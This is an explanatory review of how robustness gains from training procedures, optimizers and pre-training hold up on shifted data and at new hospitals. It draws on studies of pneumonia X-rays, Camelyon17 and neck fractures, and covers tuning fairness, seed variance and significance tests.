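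Self-supervised methods pre-train a network on images without labels, for example by teaching it to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. Researchers then train a final layer with labels and report ImageNet accuracy. New methods often beat earlier ones by only about one percentage point. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains persist on datasets similar to ImageNet, comparing twelve methods that all used a ResNet-50. Accuracies for six are below, in percent.

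| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2 | 59.6 | 20.2 | 21.6 |
| BYOL | 73.1 | 59.7 | 20.6 | 21.4 |
| SimCLR | 67.5 | 52.8 | 15.1 | 15.2 |

Across the twelve methods, the correlation between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracy was 0.99, so large differences between methods persisted, but some small ones did not. Barlow Twins fell from fourth place on ImageNet to seventh on ImageNet-V2, where the methods around it were within 0.2 points of each other. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on renditions and sketches was only about 0.6. DINO, first on ImageNet, came seventh on renditions and eighth on sketches, while MoCo led on both by about four points or more.

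Ozbulak and colleagues tested one network per method, so they couldn't measure how much another training run would change the ranking. But MoCo's lead on sketches is much larger than its deficit on ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper measured a similar lead, although the two studies probably share some published networks.

In Gavrikov and Keuper's figures, training MoCo for 1,000 passes instead of 100 raised its scores by 5.7 points on ImageNet, 5.7 on ImageNet-V2, 5.8 on ImageNet-C and 5.0 on sketches. Switching from the 1,000-pass MoCo network to DINO added 0.7 points on ImageNet but lost 6.8 on sketches.

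## What happens to accuracy at hospitals and sites the classifier has never seen?

Accuracy usually falls at a new hospital, but the drop ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points. Some classifiers do better at a new hospital than on their own test set. A change in training can prevent part of the drop if it makes the network less sensitive to something that differs between sites, such as the colour of a tissue stain. It can't help much if the new hospital defines the disease differently.

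### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The founding study of this problem is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks with CheXNet's architecture on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, separately and together, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia on X-rays not used in training.

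| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

AUC was significantly lower outside the training hospitals in three of five comparisons. The two exceptions were for single-hospital networks tested on films from Indiana, only 39 of which showed pneumonia. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the Mount Sinai network's AUC there runs from 0.674 to 0.838, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

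The network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled films but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled figure is higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did, so knowing the hospital helps greatly to rank the pooled films. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film has an AUC of 0.861.

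That figure follows from the mix of films. About 92% of the pneumonia films in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other films came from NIH. A random pneumonia film therefore outranks a random film without pneumonia in 74% of pairs (0.92 × 0.80). In another 25%, both films come from the same hospital, and these ties count half, which brings the total to about 0.86.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital a film came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. Metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the film were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have prevented the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

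To test whether pneumonia networks exploit this, they built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia at NIH (%) | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
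| 1 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the best internal score had the worst score in Indiana. This experiment changed the data, not the training procedure, but it shows how a pooled benchmark could mislead someone comparing optimizers. An optimizer that made the network better at recognising the hospital would raise the benchmark score without improving accuracy in Indiana.

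The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network identified which department each film came from without error. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so a classifier could use the department to help predict pneumonia.

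### From slight drops to large ones

Later studies have found drops of very different sizes. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed classifiers for CT and MRI scans. Only six of 342 records met their criteria, which included reporting both internal and external results. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03. One classifier for bone metastases fell only from 92.3% accuracy internally to 91.1% externally.

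Six studies are too few for a reliable median, and the review oversimplifies when it says that performance fell consistently. In two of the six, specificity rose by 2 to 4 points while sensitivity (the share of cases caught) fell by about 5, which could just mean that the classifiers raised alarms less readily. Suleman and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, which is a better guide to the spread. It found that 81% did worse on external data and that nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. For hip fractures, *Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model* reports a larger drop, from a mean AUC of 0.96 on internal test data to 0.75 on external data.

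Stable sensitivity can be misleading because specificity may still fall. In one study in the 2025 review, a network for detecting neck fractures had 85% sensitivity and 94% specificity on internal data. On scans of older trauma patients, its sensitivity was 86% but its specificity was only 70%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a fracture. With the internal figures, the network catches 85 of the fractures and raises 54 false alarms among the other 900 patients, so 61% of its alarms are correct. With the external figures, it catches 86 fractures but raises 270 false alarms, so 24% of its alarms are correct. Radiologists would check about four alarms for each fracture found, instead of fewer than two.

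The external test included only 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without, so the specificity of 70% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. About 74% of the alarms in this test were correct, but with the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would be lower where fewer than half the patients have a fracture.

Hu, Patel and Ball (2024) provide better data on the same task in *Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture Detection Competition*. They tested seven prizewinning models, all trained on the same competition scans, on every eligible emergency neck scan from one year at a Toronto trauma centre. Some of these patients had received contrast, a dye that makes blood vessels visible. The competition had excluded scans with contrast. The table gives averages over the seven models, in percent except for AUC.

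| Measure | Competition test set | Trauma centre, no contrast | Trauma centre, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a fracture | 45.9 | 4.2 | 14.5 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 87.2 | 67.0 | 81.9 |
| Specificity | 94.3 | 92.9 | 72.1 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 93.0 | 35.3 | 41.7 |
| Accuracy | 91.0 | 91.8 | 73.5 |

On scans without contrast, accuracy rose slightly even though the models missed a third of the fractures, up from an eighth. Fractures were much rarer at the trauma centre, so missing them lowered accuracy only slightly. The most accurate model missed 38 of the 55 fractures and still scored 96.1%, compared with 95.8% for calling every scan normal.

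The share of alarms that were correct also fell mostly because fractures were rarer at the trauma centre. Even if sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their competition levels, about 40% of alarms there would have been correct, compared with the 35% that Hu and colleagues measured.

The seven models had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.97 in the competition, but 0.79 to 0.92 on the trauma centre's scans without contrast. Four models that all scored 0.95 in the competition scored 0.79, 0.87, 0.90 and 0.91 at the trauma centre. The models differed in architecture as well as training, so the differences can't be attributed to a training procedure. The trauma centre had contributed other patients' scans to the competition, so AUCs might have been lower at a completely new hospital.

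### Benchmarks that hold out whole sites

Koh and colleagues designed two of the WILDS datasets to measure such drops under controlled conditions. Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset, contains about 456,000 patches from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, the fourth is used to choose settings, and the fifth is used for the final test. They chose the fifth for testing because its patches looked the most different.

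The 23-point drop described earlier, from 93.2% to 70.3%, was at the fifth hospital. At the fourth, which was also new to the classifier, accuracy averaged 84.9% over ten seeds, a drop of 8 points. The in-distribution patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so 93.2% probably overstates accuracy on new patients even at the training hospitals.

Koh and colleagues tested whether the fifth hospital's tissue was harder to classify by moving one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so at least half of the gap came from the shift rather than from harder tissue.

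Results at the fifth hospital also vary between research teams. The same network with nearly the same standard training scored 67.3% there in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) and averaged 63.9% over five seeds in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026). A team that compared its new optimizer with another team's published baseline could appear to gain six points by chance.

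The second dataset, iWildCam2020-WILDS, contains 203,029 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras. The network must identify the species in each photograph or recognise that it contains no animal. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. With so many cameras assigned at random, the new locations should be about as difficult as the old ones on average. The in-distribution test uses photographs that the training cameras took on other days.

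The main measure is macro F1. For each species, F1 combines the share of its photographs that the network finds with the share of the network's identifications of that species that are right. Macro F1 averages these scores over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. At new cameras, macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0, with a standard deviation between seeds of about 1.4. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the photographs are empty, which can keep accuracy high even when a network confuses rare species.

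Which set of new cameras was harder depends on the measure. Accuracy at the 32 validation cameras was 62.7%, nine points lower than at the test cameras, but macro F1 was six points higher. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in the species present and in the share of empty photographs.

### Changing the training while the data stay fixed

To learn whether a training gain carries over to new sites, researchers must keep the labelled data fixed, change the training procedure and test at held-out sites. Few studies appear to have done this across several hospitals while changing only the optimizer. The closest evidence comes from wildlife cameras, where Naganuma and colleagues found that SGD with momentum did slightly better than Adam at new locations. SAM did worse than ordinary training there. More studies have varied other parts of the training procedure.

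Gains from ordinary tuning may hardly carry over to new sites. In *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2025), researchers trained small classifiers on features that larger networks had extracted from tissue slides. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay, dropout and layer size on internal validation data, then compared tuned and untuned versions on 31 external tasks. The internal gain from tuning accounted for only 4% of the variation in the external gain (R² = 0.04). This is probably partly because some settings chosen for their high internal scores had scored well by luck. The researchers tuned only the final classifier, so the relation could be stronger when a whole network changes.

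A gain can also carry over to one hospital and reverse at another. Koh and colleagues tested CORAL, which penalizes differences in the network's features between training hospitals. On Camelyon17, CORAL was more accurate than standard training by 2.2 points in distribution and by 1.3 points at the fourth hospital, but less accurate by 10.8 points at the fifth. The two small gains could be due to chance, but the loss is probably too large to be. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) also found that in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift moved in opposite directions on this dataset, as Teney and colleagues had.

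Augmentation aimed at a known difference between hospitals has worked much better. Laboratories dye tissue before examining it, and the colours vary between laboratories. The 2026 study of stain augmentation kept the network and optimizer fixed and varied how training handled these colours. Its results at the fifth Camelyon17 hospital are below.

| Training | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over five seeds |
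|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9 | 11.3 |
| Matching all images to one stain colour | 78.0 | 14.7 |
| Slight random changes of stain | 80.4 | 6.6 |
| Strong random changes of stain | 88.4 | 7.3 |
| Stain changes chosen to mislead the network | 93.9 | 1.6 |

Strong random changes added 24.5 points, and the adversarial version also made results much more consistent between seeds. But researchers already knew that staining was the main difference between these hospitals, so they could aim the augmentation at it.

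Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, found a smaller benefit in photographs of the retina. They trained five architectures on each of three public datasets and tested them on the other two, with three seeds. AUC averaged 0.913 on the source dataset and 0.702 on the others, and no architecture was clearly better than the rest. Stronger colour augmentation raised AUC on the other datasets to 0.754 but left it at about 0.912 on the source dataset, so testing on the source dataset alone would not have shown the improvement.

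Pre-training can have the same effect. In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) fine-tuned networks on the same 75,312 labelled NIH X-rays, with five seeds for each kind of pre-training. The table shows a small vision transformer's average AUC over five conditions. "Boston" refers to MIMIC, a large collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital.

| Pre-training | NIH | Hanoi | Spain | Stanford |
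|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| Photographs, then NIH films without labels | 0.822 | 0.907 | 0.904 | 0.741 |
| Photographs, then Boston films without labels | 0.820 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.749 |
| Photographs, then Boston films with labels | 0.819 | 0.851 | 0.895 | 0.751 |
| Photographs, then retinal scans without labels | 0.802 | 0.773 | 0.877 | 0.723 |

The second row comes closest to isolating a change in training procedure, because it adds no films from other hospitals. The gains were 0.017 at NIH, 0.100 in Hanoi, 0.031 in Spain and 0.016 at Stanford, so the improvement carried over to every site, though by very different amounts. The NIH gain may be slightly overstated, because pre-training used 100,000 of the collection's 112,120 films, which must have included some of the test films, though without their labels.

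The NIH score was a poor guide for choosing between the better procedures. The two kinds of pre-training on Boston films scored within 0.001 of each other at NIH but 0.063 apart in Hanoi. Scores also varied more across seeds at the external sites. For the network pre-trained only on photographs, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.002 at NIH and 0.034 in Hanoi.

Removing information about the hospital does not reliably fix the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that pre-training on unlabelled films from two sites raised AUC at a third by about 0.095. Training the network to hide which site a film came from made the site harder to detect, but improved AUC only under some shifts. The films came from NIH, Stanford and Radiological Society of North America collections,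 but the last of these draws its films from the NIH collection, so not every test involved a new hospital.

### When performance holds up or improves

Several networks in Krones's study did better on data from Hanoi and Spain than on their own NIH test set. Krones suggests that differences in disease frequency, image recording and data quality may explain this. Zech and colleagues had already pointed out that a network trained on roughly labelled films may well score higher on clear examples that a doctor has selected and labelled.

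Similar equipment can also prevent a drop in performance. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test*, used blood-clotting results from hospitals that all had the same model of analyser. For each disease, they included equal numbers of patients with and without it, which removed differences in prevalence. Their classifier for heart-valve disease had an AUC of 0.950 in cross-validation and 0.949 at hospitals left out of training. For lung infection, the AUC rose from 0.802 to 0.830. The classifier was a set of decision trees using nine numbers per patient, so the result may not extend to deep networks and images.

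A classifier can do well at other hospitals and still rely on a shortcut. The most important feature for valve disease was a measure of how slowly the blood clots, and many of these patients take drugs that slow clotting. The classifier may partly be detecting the treatment, as chest X-ray classifiers detect the drain. Because hospitals everywhere prescribe these drugs, testing at another hospital wouldn't reveal the problem.

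Evidence is mixed for the common explanation that accuracy drops less when a classifier is trained on data from several hospitals. Suleman and colleagues credit such training for the steady results on bone metastases and prostate cancer, but those studies also differ from the others in task and data. Rahman and colleagues tested this directly by training on two datasets and testing on the third. The average AUC was 0.695, no better than the 0.702 from training on one dataset. Two small datasets may not contain enough variety to help.

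### Which causes of failure can training address?

In *Toward universal representations of the living*, Vallée (2026) argues that classifiers fail at new sites for several distinct reasons, including shortcuts, changes in the mix of patients and inconsistent labels. Separating these causes matters when proposing a new training procedure, because a better optimizer can't correct all of them.

Accuracy losses caused by changed equipment are the most promising to target. Stain and colour augmentation work because the disease looks much the same when the colours change. Contrast agent in neck scans is harder to imitate because the blood vessels it fills can resemble fragments of broken bone. Adding scans with contrast agent to the training data would probably help more than changing how the network learns from scans without it.

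A changed population may need no retraining at all if the only difference is how common the disease is. For a probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p). If prevalence moves from π to π′, the corrected odds are

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

A film with a 50% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai's prevalence has a 2.3% probability at NIH's. The formula for this adjustment assumes that films with pneumonia look the same at both hospitals, and so do films without it. The adjustment doesn't change the order of the films, so it can't raise a lower AUC. Other differences between patients affect the images. Worn joints and thin bones accompanied many of the fractures that Hu and colleagues' models missed, and training on more patients with these conditions could reduce such errors.

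Differences in labelling between hospitals limit the accuracy that any training procedure can achieve at a new site. Mount Sinai's labels counted a film as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. A network that reproduced those labels perfectly would still make errors when scored against NIH's. Krones's best network for Hanoi scored 0.749 on 38,240 Stanford films and 0.861 on 234 hand-labelled films from the same hospital. More accurate labels are a likely reason for the gap, though the two sets may differ in other ways.

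Labels can even make a dataset useless as a test. On G1020, a fourth collection of retinal photographs, Rahman and colleagues' networks had AUCs between 0.492 and 0.502, which is no better than guessing. This would have looked like a complete failure to generalise if networks trained on G1020 itself had not also been close to chance.

A badly placed decision threshold is the easiest problem to fix if the classifier still ranks patients well, but the glaucoma networks no longer did. At the thresholds chosen on the source data, average specificity fell from 87.0% to 50.6% on new datasets, and sensitivity fell from 83.1% to 72.6%. Rahman and colleagues then reset each threshold using 10% of the new images. This raised specificity to 67.0% but lowered sensitivity to 60.9%, so the average of the two improved by only about 2 points.

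Zech and colleagues removed the threshold problem by setting a separate threshold at each test site to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases. The Mount Sinai network then correctly ruled out pneumonia in 43% of the films without it at Mount Sinai, but in only 18% at NIH and 9% in Indiana. The Indiana figure is less reliable than the NIH one because it depends heavily on the few hardest of Indiana's 39 pneumonia films, while the NIH test included more than 200.

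## How must a comparison of training procedures be designed to support a claim of robustness?

To show that a new training procedure makes a classifier more robust, researchers must tune it and the baseline fairly, choose the settings without data from the test site, and repeat the training with several seeds. To claim that the result holds at new hospitals, they also need results from several hospitals, because films from one hospital, however many, are weak evidence about another. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a difference between the procedures as large as the gains that new optimizers usually bring.

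### Tuning both procedures fairly

A difference between two optimizers may only mean that researchers tuned one of them better. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam and RMSProp gave worse test error than SGD on CIFAR-10. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) repeated this comparison in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* and got the same ranking when they tuned only the initial learning rate. When they also tuned momentum and the constant ε, all four optimizers in the test reached nearly the same error. On CIFAR-100, SGD with momentum beat Adam when they tuned only the learning rate, but tuning everything reversed that ranking.

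Choi and colleagues argue against searching the same range of values for every optimizer, because settings with the same name can have different effects. Nesterov momentum, for example, tolerates a higher momentum value than ordinary momentum does. They gave each optimizer its own range and the same number of trials. They also checked that the best values weren't at the edge of a range, since a better value might otherwise lie just outside it.

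Using the same setting for every optimizer can make a comparison unfair. When Ruan and colleagues compared Muon, Adam and SGD on corrupted images, they tried the same 15 learning rates with each optimizer for ResNet-18 and fixed the weight decay at 0.0001. Each training step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. If SGD did best at a learning rate of 0.1 and Adam at 0.001, SGD's weights shrank 100 times as fast as Adam's, so Adam had much weaker regularization. That might explain part of Adam's deficit on ResNet-18. The objection doesn't apply to their vision transformer, for which they searched 100 combinations of learning rate and weight decay per optimizer.

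Whether to tune ε depends on the question. The best values of ε that Choi and colleagues found across four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude. Their best ImageNet result, 77.1% with Nadam, used an ε of 9,475, at which Nadam behaves much like Nesterov momentum. A team that wants a good classifier should tune ε, but one asking whether Adam's scaling of each weight's update harms robustness should limit it, as Naganuma and colleagues did.

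Choi and colleagues also argue that an optimizer can't do worse than one it can approximate, provided researchers tune it well enough for the measure being compared. Their experiments support this for ordinary test error. The argument doesn't extend to accuracy under distribution shift, because researchers normally tune on in-distribution data. The Adam setting with the highest validation accuracy could still do worse than momentum on data from a new hospital.

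The size of the tuning budget also matters. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) compared 15 optimizers on eight problems, with four learning-rate schedules and budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 tuning runs. No optimizer was best on every problem, and rankings changed with the budget and the schedule. Trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them. A team that tries ten new optimizers and reports the best has therefore tuned its own method more than the baseline, even if it never changed a learning rate. The study used fairly small networks and no transformers, so its ranking of optimizers may not apply to current classifiers.

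Later benchmarks also show that tuning can create or remove an optimizer's advantage. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), NadamW did best overall when researchers tuned its momentum setting β₁, but roughly equalled AdamW when they left β₁ at its default. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers for training language models and attributes many of the reported speedups over AdamW to poor tuning of AdamW. On the largest model, which had 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternative was only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Rankings also changed during training, so stopping a comparison early can give the wrong ranking.

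Muon may be especially sensitive to the tuning budget. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that Muon gained much more than NadamW from separate tuning on each task, and that the best ranges of learning rates for different tasks often didn't overlap. A team that copies its learning rates from ImageNet to chest X-rays could therefore underrate Muon. Reporting results at several tuning budgets, as Schmidt and colleagues did, would show whether an optimizer's lead depends on extra tuning.

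*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, including learning-rate warm-up, weight decay, gradient clipping and batch size. It also warns that using AdamW's settings for a new optimizer can put the new optimizer at a disadvantage.

Researchers must also decide what to hold equal, such as the number of steps or the training time. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) defines a speedup as the amount of a resource the baseline needs to reach a target, divided by the amount the new method needs. If the baseline reaches a target loss in 98,000 steps and a new method does so in 70,000, the new method is 1.4 times as fast in steps. But if each of its steps takes twice as long, as with SAM, it is 0.7 times as fast in seconds. This choice also affects comparisons of accuracy, so Foret and colleagues let SGD train for twice as many passes as SAM.

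### Choosing settings without the test data

If a team testing a classifier at a new hospital chose the learning rate that works best there, the result would overstate how well the training procedure works at a hospital that has supplied no labelled films. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured the effect of choosing settings this way on the seven DomainBed datasets. They compared ordinary training with eight methods designed to generalise to new sources, trying 20 randomly chosen settings of every method for each test source.

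They then chose among the 20 models in three ways. The first used data held back from the training sources. The second left out each training source in turn and chose the settings with the best average on the omitted sources. The third used data from the test source, which they don't consider a valid way to run a benchmark. The table compares the shifted accuracy, in percent, of ordinary training and invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features with which the same final layer works best for every source.

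| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from training sources | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training source left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test source | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Using test data raised the average for ordinary training by 1.9 points without any improvement in the training method. It also reversed the ranking, but IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind on average. A paper that reported only the last row could present IRM as the better method, although a developer without test data would have gained nothing from using IRM.

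None of the eight specialised methods beat the average for ordinary training by more than a point under any of the three selection rules. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this improvement to a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. The same changes might also help the specialised methods, so they don't conclude that those methods are useless. But their results show that a weak baseline can easily make a new method look robust.

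*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that saved models with high accuracy on familiar validation data often did poorly on the test source, and suggests that spurious correlations in the validation data lead to poor choices. In DomainBed, choosing settings by leaving out each training source in turn gave lower average accuracy than choosing them on familiar data, mostly because of Colored MNIST.

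Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings. For an optimizer, that includes the rule for stopping training. Developers can reasonably use a hospital's own labelled films to choose settings, provided they test the classifier on other patients.

### Why one training run is not enough

Two networks that differ only in their random seed can score the same on the benchmark and still perform differently after a shift. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with similar in-distribution accuracy. The seed can then determine which of these models a run produces. If the training data instead led every network to rely on the chest drain, repeated runs would all fail on the same kind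 of patient.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on about 300 million images, varying only the seed and the starting values of the new layer. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The four corruptions are at their highest severity.

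| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, accuracy varied more than 20 times as much between ResNet-50 runs as it did on ImageNet. Pre-training on far more data didn't remove this variation. Nobody could have reliably picked the robust runs by their ImageNet accuracy, because it correlated only weakly with accuracy on corrupted images, and the confidence intervals for the correlations included zero.

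D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease from different random starting values. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. The new camera type supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference in variation remained in a statistical test that accounted for this (p = 0.007). The probabilities from two of the copies were similarly reliable for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type.

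The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on how much results vary under the shift. If each procedure has n runs and the standard deviation between runs is s, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

s√(2/n)

The table shows how large an observed difference must be to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, assuming the results of both procedures vary equally. A difference is significant at this level if two equally good procedures would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

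| Test | Standard deviation (points) | 3 seeds each | 5 seeds each | 10 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Pixelated ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Fifth Camelyon17 hospital | 6.4 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 6.0 |

Three seeds are enough to detect a small gain on ImageNet, but too few to detect most of the gains that an optimizer could plausibly bring at the fifth Camelyon17 hospital. Adding test images doesn't help much, because the variation between seeds comes from training.

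Muon's small lead over SGD on ResNet-18 is a useful case to work through. Over three seeds each, Muon averaged 32.17% on ImageNet-C with a standard deviation of 0.22, and SGD averaged 31.85% with a standard deviation of 0.13. The difference is 0.32 points, and its standard error is

√(0.22²/3 + 0.13²/3) ≈ 0.148

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives t ≈ 2.2. With so few runs, the standard deviations are uncertain, so the threshold for significance is higher than the usual 1.96. A standard formula for samples with unequal variances gives about 3 degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold to 3.18. The p-value is about 0.12, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.15 to 0.79 points. These data are compatible with no difference and with a useful gain for Muon. If the averages and standard deviations stayed the same, five seeds per optimizer would make the difference significant.

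Muon's lead over Adam on the vision transformer is much clearer. The same calculation gives t ≈ 9, so differences between seeds are very unlikely to explain it. But without clean accuracies, the lead still isn't evidence of effective robustness.

Rerunning the best setting with new seeds also doesn't show how much luck was involved in the search that found it. Schmidt and colleagues tuned with a single seed and then repeated the best setting with ten, and they note that tuning sometimes picked a "lucky" seed whose result didn't hold up. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. Few teams could train that many, but repeating a small search two or three times would show whether one procedure did well only because its search happened to find a good setting.

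### Comparing two models on the same images

A hospital choosing between two trained classifiers only needs to compare those models, not the procedures that produced them, because it will use the models as they are. The best way is to test both on the same images and look at those that only one model classifies correctly, since the rest don't affect the difference in accuracy.

Suppose that on 10,000 images, only model A is right on 215 and only model B is right on 185. Model A is 30 images ahead, or 0.3 percentage points. If the models were equally good, each of these 400 images would be equally likely to favour either one, so A's lead would have a standard deviation of √400 = 20 images. This gives

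z = (215 − 185) / √(215 + 185) = 1.5

The p-value is about 0.13, which is not significant. A split of 220 to 180 would give z = 2, just over the threshold of 1.96.

Comparing the two models image by image makes the test much more sensitive. If both models were about 76% accurate and researchers treated their scores as coming from separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points instead of 0.2, and a lead of 0.4 points would look like noise.

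Even a significant result here applies only to the two trained models. It can't establish that one optimizer is better, since another seed might reverse the order. On average, two ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues trained with the same procedure gave different predictions on 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

### Why several hospitals are needed

All the images from one hospital share its scanners, its staff and its way of labelling disease. If a new training procedure suits that hospital's scanners, it may improve the results for thousands of patients at once. Those results are good evidence that the procedure works at that hospital, but they aren't thousands of independent tests of whether it works at other hospitals.

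A simple formula shows the effect. Let τ be the standard deviation of the procedure's true gain between hospitals, and let e be the error at each hospital that comes from testing a limited number of films. If researchers test at k hospitals chosen at random, the standard error of the average gain is

√((τ² + e²) / k)

Suppose the gain varies between hospitals with a standard deviation τ of 3 points, and a test on 10,000 films from one hospital measures the gain there with a standard error of 0.2 points. If only one hospital is tested, the standard error of the estimated average gain across hospitals is 3.0 points, and it remains 3.0 even with a million films. Spreading the same 10,000 films evenly over ten hospitals raises the error at each to about 0.63 points but lowers the standard error of the average to 0.97. Gains can differ this much between hospitals. CORAL was slightly better than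 standard training at one Camelyon17 hospital and 10.8 points worse at another.

Leave-one-site-out testing lets researchers use every hospital for both training and testing, which helps when they have only a few. With five hospitals, they tune and train both procedures on four, test both on the fifth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test site once. This gives five differences in accuracy. They should average over seeds within each hospital before comparing the procedures. Tuning must start again each time, because settings chosen with all five hospitals would depend on films from the test hospital.

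The sign test is a simple way to assess the five differences. If the two procedures were equally good, each hospital would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability that all five favour the same procedure is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

A two-sided sign test on the five Camelyon17 hospitals cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however large the gains. Even if one training procedure outperforms the other at all five, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.063. At least six hospitals are needed, since six out of six gives 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.031.

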